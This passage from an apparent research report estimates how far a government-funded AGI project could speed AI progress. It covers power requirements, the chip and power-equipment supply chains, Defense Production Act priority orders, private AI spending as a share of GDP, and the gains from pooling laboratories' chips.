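Power stations and grid connections have to cover peak demand, not just the average. Designers also like a margin, and at Brookhaven they planned the racks around the manufacturer's rating, with about 27% to spare. A realistic requirement is therefore 15 to 18.5 gigawatts, at least twice what Berg and Ho assumed. It could be higher, because 40% is a fast rate of improvement for chips. At the 33% that EPRI uses as its baseline, the full rating comes to 21 gigawatts.

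### Whether power would stop the project

Berg and Ho conclude that electricity would constrain the project less than chips would, at least for a while. They suggest two ways of finding 7.4 gigawatts, one of which is to use new gas plants. Developers had scheduled 8.8 gigawatts of gas capacity for 2027 that nobody had planned in 2021. This is enough to supply 7.4 gigawatts but barely half of what the project would really need.

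The other is to enlarge a site that companies are already building and use the Defense Production Act to get the remaining power from nearby power stations. Berg and Ho consider Abilene in Texas, with about 3.4 gigawatts planned, and Homer City in Pennsylvania, with about 4.5. Expanding either to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2% of generating capacity in Texas or 6% in Pennsylvania. At 18.5 gigawatts, the shares rise to 10% and 29%. A government might be able to take 2% of a state's capacity without serious disruption, but taking more than a quarter would cause shortages.

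The difficulty in powering the project would be construction time rather than cost. Berg and Ho estimate that generating plant for 7.4 gigawatts would cost about $8 billion, so 18.5 gigawatts would cost about $20 billion, less than 3% of the project's three-year budget. But Epoch AI had found that recent plants of more than 3 gigawatts took about five years to build. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate programme had only 0.3 gigawatts running by April 2026 and should pass 9 gigawatts in 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A national project would need twice that capacity two years sooner, and at one site rather than Stargate's several.

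If the project could get only 7.4 gigawatts, it could run 40–50% of its chips, depending on how much margin its designers left. At fourfold annual growth, that is a loss of six to eight months, so correcting the power error alone reduces the estimated acceleration from two years to about 16 to 18 months.

Power would be much less of a problem if the project linked several sites. Berg and Ho deliberately analysed a single site as the hardest case. Their second calculation counts chips that Nvidia would sell to US companies with or without a project, and those companies would have to find electricity for them anyway. The project would need to connect data centres that already had power instead of bringing all the power to one place. EPRI says engineers have already synchronised training between data centres 15 to 50 miles apart. The 96 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, most of them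 in the United States, have a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts. Berg and Ho were therefore probably right that power would not stop the project, but for a distributed run and not for the single site they analysed.

### The authors' caveats

Berg and Ho point out that a war might prompt a government to start a national project, and that a war over Taiwan would make it harder for Nvidia to supply the chips. If deliveries stopped after the first year, the project would have a quarter of its planned computing power and lose a year of the acceleration. If they stopped after the second, it would lose five months.

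But companies would lose their supply too. Private training runs would no longer grow fourfold a year, and a government that had pooled the existing chips would keep its lead for as long as the shortage lasted. War could therefore delay AGI and still increase the acceleration, because the acceleration is measured against what companies would have done in the same circumstances. Berg and Ho add that war might give a government more reason to continue the project.

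Epoch AI's calculation assumes that chip prices stay on trend however much the government buys. If the extra demand raised prices by 30%, the same budget would buy 23% less computing power, and the acceleration would be two months shorter. If prices doubled, it would be six months shorter. A 30% rise is plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting AI chips has risen by about that much this year, mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI have been buying so much computing time. The loss is still small because the acceleration depends on the logarithm of computing power, and it would be smaller if the government took over companies' orders instead of adding its own.

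A shortage of chips reduces the gain only logarithmically, but each month of delay in preparing the run reduces it by a month. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would use 500 times as much compute as Grok 3. If engineers were willing to scale up only tenfold at a time, they would need intermediate test runs of about 4×10²⁷ and 4×10²⁸ FLOP first. If each took 100 days, the project would lose nearly seven months.

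Engineers could avoid some of this by testing while they waited for more chips. The first year's purchases, about 4 million H100-equivalents, could do 3×10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. This plan works only if nothing serious goes wrong, since a fault discovered in the second run might take months to fix. Engineers would also have to prepare a much larger dataset, and EPRI suggests that this work may be one reason training compute has kept growing about fourfold a year through many changes in the industry. If so, companies have been scaling up training about as fast as the work allows, and a project with unlimited chips might not go much faster.

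The estimate assumes full political support. Congress would have to vote for $244 billion a year, companies would have to give up their chips or lose them by law, and customers would have to do without AI services during the training run. The project would also have to start on time. After a year's delay, a fixed budget would buy only 30% more computing power, while private training runs would have grown fourfold. Each year of delay would shorten the two-year acceleration by about ten months, so a project that started two years late would have a lead of only about four months. No such project began in 2025 or 2026.

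The gain from pooling chips does not shrink over time in the same way. As long as several companies split the chips, merging their stocks multiplies what the leader has, whenever the merger happens. The one-year figure in Berg and Ho's footnote is therefore more robust than the two-year figure in their headline. Pooling requires no Apollo-sized budget or extra power station, but the government must be able to make rival companies share.

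## Late 2025: lead times for chips and power

In Berg and Ho's scenario, the project could use its chips almost as soon as it had paid for them. In late 2025 Epoch AI argued that buying computing power would soon take much longer. It said laboratories had grown so large that their next expansions would depend on new data centres, power stations and chip plants, and that larger expansions would take longer.

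| Spending on compute | What a laboratory has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | More machines in existing chip plants | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip plant | 4–5 years |

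Lead time rises from nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion, or about a year for each tenfold increase. Epoch AI applied this rule to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was expanding it about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would reach a trillion-dollar cluster, 67 times as large, in a little over five years, around 2030. With lengthening lead times, Epoch AI expects it around 2035.

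The rule alone does not explain a five-year delay. A 67-fold increase is 1.8 tenfold steps, which would add less than two years if OpenAI had to wait only once. Epoch AI says the delays accumulate because investors want to see the results of one expansion before they pay for the next, but it does not show the arithmetic. It also gives an estimate of eight months per tenfold step and calls four months plausible, so 2035 is a rough date. The slowdown applies to a laboratory's total stock of chips, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if laboratories gave them a larger share.

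### Investor caution and construction time

Epoch AI attributes the delay to two causes, and a government could remove only one of them, investors' caution. Investors do not know how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and check the returns. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. A government that wanted AGI for strategic reasons could order the whole expansion at once.

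Epoch AI's lead times give an idea of how much time that would save. Suppose a cautious company builds $3 billion of compute, then $30 billion, then $300 billion, and starts each step only when the previous one is running. At the middle of each range, the waits are 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5 years, or 8.5 in total. A government that ordered the last step immediately would wait 4.5 years, saving four. Shortening the remaining wait would require faster construction. Real companies overlap their steps, so the saving would be smaller.

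Companies have also become much less cautious. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine large cloud companies, five American and four Chinese, will spend $957 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). In August 2026 an Epoch AI study of Anthropic's expansion, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint on frontier compute. This could change quickly. In October investors sold AI stocks because they worried about the debts of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. A government guarantee would be worth more if such a selloff lasted, but at present companies already have the money the state would be offering.

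Data centres have also gone up faster than Epoch AI first assumed. It had expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after planning began. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) now gives 2028. In November 2025 Epoch AI (2025) found that companies could build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. It measured this from satellite images and permits, counting from when land clearing became visible. The two years therefore exclude time spent finding land, arranging power and ordering equipment, and a project starting from nothing would still have to do much of that work.

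### The chip supply chain

Different countries control different stages of AI chip production. Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers in a chip plant, or fab. A packaging plant then adds high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Capacity in 2026 | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | About 65 of the machines used for the most advanced chips | 30% more in 2027, perhaps another 30% in 2028 |
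| Wafer plants | TSMC (Taiwan) | $60–64 billion of investment this year, with demand above supply | 2–3 years to build a plant |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Not published | New plants under construction in Taiwan and Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Not published, but in short supply | Probably about 2 years to equip an existing plant |

**Lithography.** ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest details on advanced chips. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard version at around 65 machines in 2026. It plans to add 30% for 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 and then 110. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that by October the company had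 concluded even this would not fully meet demand. Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that customers already want to place orders for 2030.

A chipmaker usually waits 12 to 18 months for a lithography machine, then needs more time to install it and start producing good chips. Epoch AI assumes the whole process takes two years. On that schedule, a state project that paid for extra machines in early 2027 would get no additional chips from them before early 2029, and only if ASML had capacity to fill the order.

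Estimates differ on how far extra money could speed up ASML itself. Saville (2026), who runs a manufacturing technology company, estimates in *The Universal Bottleneck* that doubling EUV output would take five to seven years even with Manhattan Project-style mobilisation. Saville puts ASML's output at only 48 machines a year. The German company Zeiss polishes the mirrors inside each machine to near-atomic flatness, and each mirror takes weeks to polish and check. ASML plans to raise output by about 70% in two years, so Saville's estimate looks too slow. But ASML made those plans when customers were already offering it as much business as it could take, so it isn't clear that a new American buyer would make it go faster.

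**Wafer plants.** TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build, as TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports, and supply is likely to stay tight for about three years. Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years is longer because it includes permits and the period after opening when many chips are faulty. TSMC is expanding on an unusual scale, with almost 25 projects under way. Over the next few years it plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*. Its new plants for 3-nanometre chips, one of its most advanced types, will open as follows:

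- Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027
- Arizona, in the third quarter of 2027
- a second new plant in Tainan, in the first half of 2028
- Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028

TSMC's Arizona plant shows that a chip factory can be far from production after its building is finished. TSMC had completed construction by April 2026, when Focus Taiwan reported its plans, but will not begin mass production until at least 15 months later. In October it was still installing equipment (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*). The US government can speed up permits and construction in Arizona, but the machines come largely from suppliers with other customers waiting.

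Money does not limit TSMC either. An Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year is about four times the company's planned investment for 2026. According to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, TSMC told investors in October that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 and that equipment was scarce too. It had checked whether its customers could finance and power their planned data centres, including by sending a team to the United States, and still found that demand exceeded supply.

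박 also reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 5–9% a year. The computing power of AI chips has grown far faster because chips have improved and because AI has taken wafers from other products, but fewer wafers are now left to take. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If it had taken over all the rest, its output would have risen by a little under half, equal to about three months of progress at fourfold annual growth. This estimate is rough because AI chips earn more per wafer than most, so other products may use more than 32% of wafers, though many of those wafers come from older plants that cannot make AI chips.

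**Packaging and memory.** TSMC also dominates advanced packaging. It already mass-produces packages five times as large as the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and Wei doubts any other company can. The packaging plant it is building in Arizona would let it finish some American-made chips without sending them to Asia, but the plant has to compete for the same memory.

Memory is the part of the supply chain that American money can least easily influence. South Korean companies make most high-bandwidth memory, and TrendForce blames memory shortages in particular for the rising price of AI server racks. Makers of advanced memory also buy ASML's machines, so expanding memory and processor production at the same time puts more demand on ASML. The United States has some influence through Micron, but a project would still need Korean memory to build as many chips as Berg and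 Ho describe.

The US could therefore help fund construction in Arizona, pay suppliers in advance and pay more for early delivery. It could also compensate phone makers and other customers who give up their place in the queue. But the largest gains depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose governments might object to supplying a US programme to reach AGI first.

### Power for the largest sites

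As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's database is Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment can draw 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 can draw 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene can draw 824. Cooling and other equipment would add roughly 20–40% at peak.

Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record power capacity has doubled every ten months. Those rates equal 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, so the largest sites have been getting about 43% more computing from each megawatt every year, close to the 40% that Berg and Ho assumed for new chips.

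Companies' plans suggest that the power record will now grow more slowly. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in May 2028. That is 2.2 times New Carlisle's capacity, whereas doubling every ten months would have brought the record to about 3,800 megawatts. A developer could still build a larger site by then, but sites take up to two years to build, so any rival should already be visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's lead-time argument implies this kind of slowdown, and it is happening while money is plentiful.

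The equipment that generates and delivers electricity has long queues:

- **Gas turbines.** Saville puts the backlog at seven years. Even with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, he thinks manufacturers would need four to five years to expand much. Each turbine blade is a single crystal of nickel alloy that takes 48 to 72 hours to solidify, and a new foundry spends two to three years learning to cast them reliably.
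- **Transformers.** These convert electricity to the voltage a site can use. Saville gives a wait of 128 to 160 weeks, and Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investor's memo, gives more than 160. Expanding production would take three to four years, because factories need a special electrical steel and workers who can wind the coils.
- **Grid connections.** The wait depends on the local network, so there is no useful national figure. Developers' choices show how serious the problem is. xAI ran its first Colossus site on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*.

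Developers increasingly plan to generate their own electricity. Of the data centres over 100 megawatts that companies proposed in the first half of 2026, the largest would have no grid connection, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026). This avoids waiting for transmission lines but means buying generators from the same overstretched manufacturers. Local opposition and new legislation are growing obstacles too. Uptime's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 new proposals worldwide in those six months and lists these obstacles among the reasons that some may never open.

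The turbine and transformer figures are the weakest evidence here, since they come from a blog and an investment firm. Developers have finished gigawatt sites in two years, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless the developers ordered equipment long before they broke ground, or found smaller generators and spare grid capacity. A project starting in 2027 would have done neither, and the easiest sites would already be in use.

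### What priority orders can do

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government put its own orders first. Under Commerce Department rules, officials can rate a contract DO, which puts it ahead of ordinary orders, or DX, which puts it ahead of DO and ordinary orders. The US-China Commission wanted the DX rating for AI. A company that receives a rated order generally has to accept it and reschedule other customers if it could not otherwise deliver on time. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a data centre's priority extends to the maker of the steel in its transformers.

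The law applies to companies operating in the United States, so the government has more influence over chips than the location of the factories suggests. Officials cannot order TSMC to rearrange production in Taiwan, but they could require Nvidia to deliver its chips to the project first. Nvidia would then send the government chips that TSMC had made for Microsoft or Meta. This would not require Taiwan's agreement or change the total number of chips.

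A second part of the act helps companies expand production through grants, loans and promises to buy their output. A third part lets competitors coordinate without breaking antitrust law, which could help laboratories share chips.

The government used these powers during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the results depended on what was scarce. In April 2020 the health department gave General Motors a $489 million rated contract for 30,000 ventilators, which the company delivered by the end of August. General Motors could do this because ventilators need assembly lines and ordinary components, and a car-parts factory in Indiana had room. The Defense Department also paid a Maine company, Puritan, $75.5 million to double its production of testing swabs, and this too added supply within months.

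Priority for vaccines, by contrast, moved vaccine makers to the front of the queue for filters, vials and the factories that fill them, and other medicines lost their places. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics announced that its drug for thyroid eye disease, Tepezza, would run short because its manufacturer, Catalent, had to make room for government vaccine orders. Patients went without for months. Most people would accept that trade in a pandemic, but it shows that a government taking over capacity already in use can harm the people who relied on it.

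Suppose a factory builds ten transformers a month and has 300 on order, so a new customer waits 30 months. The project places a rated order for 60. It receives them all within six months, two years before it would otherwise have received its first, and each of the 300 earlier orders arrives six months late. The factory's output does not change. If the delayed customers are AI companies, their sites open later, and the project gets its own computing sooner at the expense of the laboratories it wants to beat. If they are electric utilities or housing developers, AI as a whole gains and those customers bear the delay.

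Spending more money without a priority rating has much the same effect when supply is short. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to rise only 32% in 2026, while the nine cloud companies' investment rises 106%. For 2027, it expects revenue from AI servers to grow 92% and shipments about 36%, so the average server would cost about 40% more. Some of the extra money buys better machines, but some covers more expensive components and the advance payments suppliers now demand.

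Those figures allow a rough estimate of how many servers a state project would take from private buyers. Adding $244 billion to the companies' $957 billion would raise spending by 25%. If shipments responded to spending as they have this year, they would rise by about 9%. The project, with a fifth of the spending, would get about 22 servers for every 100 the companies now buy. About nine would be additional, and 13 would otherwise have gone to private buyers. The estimate probably overstates the crowding out, because it infers suppliers' response to extra money from a single year's growth and ignores improvements in each server. Even so, a large part of an Apollo-sized budget would go on outbidding the companies already building AI.

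Power would have the same problem. Berg and Ho put their single-site run at 7.4 gigawatts, but the corrected figure is 15 gigawatts or more. According to *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026), developers worldwide had a little over 23 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction. A project that used priority orders to take the equipment for two-thirds of that capacity would stop work at many other sites.

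### What a project begun in early 2027 could have running

The table applies these lead times to a project that has its money and legal powers in early 2027. It converts power into computing at 2.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, based on Epoch AI's forecast of 3.7 million H100-equivalents on about 1,680 megawatts for Hyperion.

| By the end of | Sites and power | Chips | What would not be ready |
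|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Sites that companies have built. The largest would be Hyperion, with about 1.7 gigawatts and 3.7 million H100-equivalents, if it opens as planned at the start of January 2028 | Chips that companies had already ordered, which the project gets by pooling or priority | Any site the project began itself |
| 2028 | A first new site of about 1 gigawatt, or 2.2 million H100-equivalents. Fairwater in Wisconsin would have about 2.3 gigawatts, or 5 million | The same sources, with more output from TSMC's planned plants in Arizona, Tainan and Kumamoto | Extra wafers from machines ordered in 2027, and transformers ordered without priority |
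| 2030 | Several gigawatts on one campus. The largest system would need 9 gigawatts if the trend that Epoch AI found in 2025 continued | Extra output from TSMC plants that the project helped to equip from 2029, and perhaps from a new plant in Taiwan | A new chip plant in the United States and a large increase in turbine production, both due in 2031 or 2032 |

When it opened, the project's first new site would be less than half the size of the largest private one. The project would do better to take over a company's nearly finished site and add buildings to it, as Berg and Ho suggested for Abilene. Even Hyperion could perform only about 2.6×10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days with 8-bit arithmetic, an eighth of the compute in the run that Berg and Ho expected by the end of 2027. The government would have to link many companies' sites to reach their figure in 100 days.

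The United States might already have enough chips for a project of the size Berg and Ho describe. Its five largest cloud companies had the equivalent of 14 million H100s at the end of 2025. If that number has since grown 2.5-fold a year, as fast as sales of AI chips have grown, it passed Berg and Ho's 27 million in autumn 2026, more than a year early. Those chips already have buildings and electricity, though nearly all of them are in use. If the government could take control of them, it would have more computing power in 2027 than it could get by ordering new chips that year. Any factories it paid for would add little before 2029.

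## 2026: private spending passes the Manhattan and Apollo shares

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. A government that matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would spend about $125 billion in a whole year.

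The quarter's total was 84% higher than a year earlier. The four companies have also raised their plans for 2026 as a whole since January:

| Company | 2026 plan as of January | 2026 plan as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
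| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Between July and October, Microsoft cut $5 billion from its plan because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity, not because it lacked money. Companies have said spending will rise again next year, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

### Spending as a share of GDP

US GDP is about $32 trillion in 2026, so the four companies' planned spending is about 2.3% of it. That is almost six times the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4% and nearly three times the 0.8% that Berg and Ho give for Apollo. But some of this money is not for AI, and some goes abroad. In the third quarter, for example, only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to AWS, its cloud-computing division.

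Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) adjusts for both problems. The bank's economists subtracted what the largest cloud companies were already spending in 2022, added private and foreign companies, and used announced projects to estimate where the investment takes place. They forecast $1 trillion of investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States.

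The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, put AI investment at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. She added up three things from national statistics and market research:

- spending on computers beyond what the 2015–2022 trend would predict
- construction of data centres
- networking equipment for data centres

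The figure is low partly because it covers only private investment inside the United States. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure happens there. The figure is also early, and the four companies' spending rose by more than half between the first quarter and the third. If Juniewicz's measure had grown as fast, it would now be about 1.3%.

Imports reduce AI's effect on economic growth, as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) explains, but they don't account for the gap. When a company buys a foreign-made server, statisticians count the whole price as investment and then subtract the same amount as an import. The purchase adds almost nothing to GDP, but it still counts as spending in a comparison with the Manhattan Project.

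| Spending | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo | Peak year | 0.4% (Congressional Research Service) or 0.8% (Berg and Ho) |
| AI investment in the US, Juniewicz | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| AI investment in the US, Goldman Sachs | 2026 | 1.8% |
| Capital expenditure of four companies | 2026 | 2.3% |
| AI investment in the US, Goldman Sachs forecast | 2027 | 2.5% |
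| Capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies, analysts' forecast | 2027 | 3.1% |

The last row comes from *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026). Slok is chief economist at Apollo Global Management, an investment firm unrelated to the Moon programme. Analysts expect private spending to stay at around 3% of GDP until 2029, whereas spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme stayed at its peak only briefly.

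When private spending passed the two programmes depends on the measure. The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure was already 0.6% of GDP in 2023 by Slok's figures, and by The Overshoot's estimates it was 1% in early 2025 and 2% a year later. But those totals cover more than AI, including warehouses and ordinary cloud services. On Juniewicz's stricter measure, private AI investment had matched the higher Apollo figure by early 2026.

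The spending is divided among rivals, and much of it pays for computers that serve customers, so it does not mean that any one company is running its own Manhattan Project. A 2025 forecast put the leading laboratory's spending on computing at up to $40 billion in 2026, which is about 0.13% of GDP, or a third of the Manhattan share.

### What governments are paying for

The executive order launching the Genesis Mission in November 2025, published in the Federal Register, describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission's purpose, however, is to use AI to speed up science. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Energy Department is to build a platform in which AI helps run experiments and each result guides the next prediction.

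The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) sets out goals such as finding the causes of childhood cancers, improving the electricity grid and designing parts for nuclear weapons. No part of the mission pays for a large training run. The goal closest to AI development is using AI to design more efficient chips, which, if it works, could eventually make computing cheaper for everyone, including the laboratories trying to build AGI.

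More than 15 agencies are contributing to the $5 billion, and much of it doesn't appear to be new money. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that total federal funding for science is set to fall in 2027. The spending is also spread over several years. The Defense Department, for example, plans to contribute over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

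The Energy Department's 278 projects account for only a small part of the total. According to GovConWire, they came out of a $293 million call for proposals. That averages about $1 million per project. Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories 87. The largest award is $60 million over three years, for using AI to build and run nuclear power plants more cheaply, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

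In October 2026 the White House announced more than $6 billion of further science initiatives, according to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026). They include $1.8 billion for computer models of living cells and $215 million for a competition to build quantum computers. Another $2.4 billion is computing and technical support that 11 companies have promised to the Genesis Mission, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. This is the reverse of a state-funded AGI project, in which the government would pay for the companies' computing.

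The announcement says the Genesis Mission will use "superintelligence", but the administration now uses that word for AI in general. A September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to adopt the term.

Europe's planned AI gigafactories are closer to a project for building advanced AI, because they are large computing centres. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that there would be seven, at a total cost of about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. Companies could use them to train large models, but the Commission's stated aim is to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, and nobody has given the centres the goal of reaching AGI. The computing would also be divided among seven sites. Every two weeks, the four American companies spend about as much as the whole plan would cost. They spend the equivalent of the Genesis Mission's $5 billion in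 a little over two days.

No government programme described here is meant to build AGI, and none is large enough to change when it arrives.

### Calls for public ownership

In 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of the largest AI companies. Senior officials in the Trump administration reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares in them or a portion of their profits. Calls for outright nationalisation returned after Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public straight away.

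The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, by Adam Thierer, lists the usual reasons for proposing government control of AI as safety, security, protecting jobs and sharing wealth, but not speed. Thierer opposes all the proposals and expects them to slow AI down, because officials would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support, a choice now made by trial and error through competition. He bases this prediction on general economic reasoning and doesn't estimate how much slower progress would be.

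A public stake need not change the pace of AI at all. If the government bought existing shares, the money would go to the shareholders who sold them, not toward chips. If a company issued new shares to the government, it could spend the proceeds on computing, but investors are already willing to buy such shares. A stake could matter more later. A government that owned half of several rival laboratories would have a say in whether they pooled their chips, the step that Berg and Ho found would make the biggest difference without new spending.

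### How much new money would add

When Berg and Ho made their estimate, $244 billion a year was about what Nvidia's American customers were expected to spend on AI hardware. Companies now spend several times as much on AI, so the same programme would increase the total by a smaller proportion. The table shows total spending with the state's contribution as a multiple of spending without it. The last two rows compare the same sums with the budget of one leading laboratory.

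| Compared with | Yearly spending | Adding a Manhattan share ($125 billion) | Adding an Apollo share ($250 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide AI investment, Goldman Sachs | $1 trillion | 1.13× | 1.25× |
| Capital expenditure of the four companies | $730 billion | 1.17× | 1.34× |
| US AI investment, Goldman Sachs | $581 billion | 1.22× | 1.43× |
| All computing at one leading laboratory | About $40 billion | 4.1× | 7.3× |
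| Research computing at that laboratory | About $20 billion | 7.3× | 13.5× |

The $40 billion comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), published in April 2025 alongside the AI 2027 scenario, which imagines AI research becoming automated within a few years. The $20 billion is based on the assumption that the laboratory uses half its computing for research, as OpenAI did in 2025.

Dean's projections of computing power have held up well so far. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then and that about 16 million were running, because new chips take around three months to install. Spending has grown faster than Dean expected. Dean forecast that AI data centres would cost $600 billion worldwide in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and Goldman Sachs's broader count of AI investment has already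 reached $1 trillion.

The forecast also put the leading laboratory's annualised revenue at $50 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $105 billion by August (Epoch AI, 2026), so at least one of them passed $50 billion months before the forecast date. The leading laboratory's actual budget is therefore probably above $40 billion, which would make the last two rows of the table somewhat too high.

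Dean was wrong about how laboratories would use their chips. Dean's forecast included a training run of 4×10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026, eight times the size of Grok 4's. Even allowing for undisclosed runs, the gap is big enough to suggest that extra money would go mostly to running experiments and serving customers, as the laboratories' own money does.

The sector-wide multipliers are much smaller than the single-laboratory ones because they include every company's spending. If every company's computing brings AGI closer, a Manhattan share adds about a sixth to the useful spending. But most of the $730 billion does little for AGI, because it pays for online shopping, advertising and ordinary cloud services as well as AI products. If only the leading laboratory's research matters, the same money is a far larger addition.

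But the laboratory would get far less than a sevenfold increase, because it could not spend the money at today's prices. Dean's forecast implies that a laboratory pays about $10,000 to use one H100-equivalent for a year. At that price, $125 billion would rent 12.5 million of them, more than anyone has idle. That is more than three-quarters of the AI chips running at the end of 2025, or nearly a third of the current stock if it has grown 2.5-fold since.

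Estimating how many chips each share could buy gives a more realistic answer. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its spending on compute has been growing threefold a year. If its chip count grows at the same rate, it will have about 5.2 million at the end of 2026 and use about 2.6 million for research. One H100-equivalent in 2026, including its share of the building, costs about $24,000 in Dean's forecast and $43,000 on Berg and Ho's assumptions. At those prices, a Manhattan share would buy 2.9 to 5.2 million H100-equivalents, and an Apollo share 5.8 to 10.4 million.

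If all the purchased chips went to the leading laboratory's research, a Manhattan share would multiply its research computing by two to three in the first year, and an Apollo share by three to five. This assumes that manufacturers could deliver the chips on time, which is unlikely while supply is short. The multiplier would grow if the state repeated the purchase every year and private growth slowed, because the chips last for several years. If the laboratory kept tripling its own computing, the second year's purchase would add proportionally less than the first.

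Many of these chips would also otherwise go to the leader's rivals. A programme that let OpenAI run experiments three times as fast by taking chips from Anthropic and Google might not bring AGI much closer.

### What consolidation would give now

Consolidation would give the leading developer more computing power without waiting for new chips. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone.

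The ratio has probably changed little since then. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the number of chips grew threefold at OpenAI in 2026, fourfold at Anthropic, and 2.5-fold at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, in line with world sales, the five would have 18 million chips at the end of the year, again about 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. Anthropic's faster growth raises the ratio, while the slower growth of the other three lowers it.

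Adding state money to a merger gives the following, with the ranges reflecting the two estimates of what a chip costs:

| State action | Largest project's computing, as a multiple of the leading laboratory's |
|---|---|
| Buying chips for the leader with a Manhattan share | 1.6–2.0× |
| Buying chips for the leader with an Apollo share | 2.1–3.0× |
| Merging the five laboratories, with no new money | 3.5× |
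| Merging them and spending a Manhattan share | 4.0–4.5× |
| Merging them and spending an Apollo share | 4.6–5.5× |

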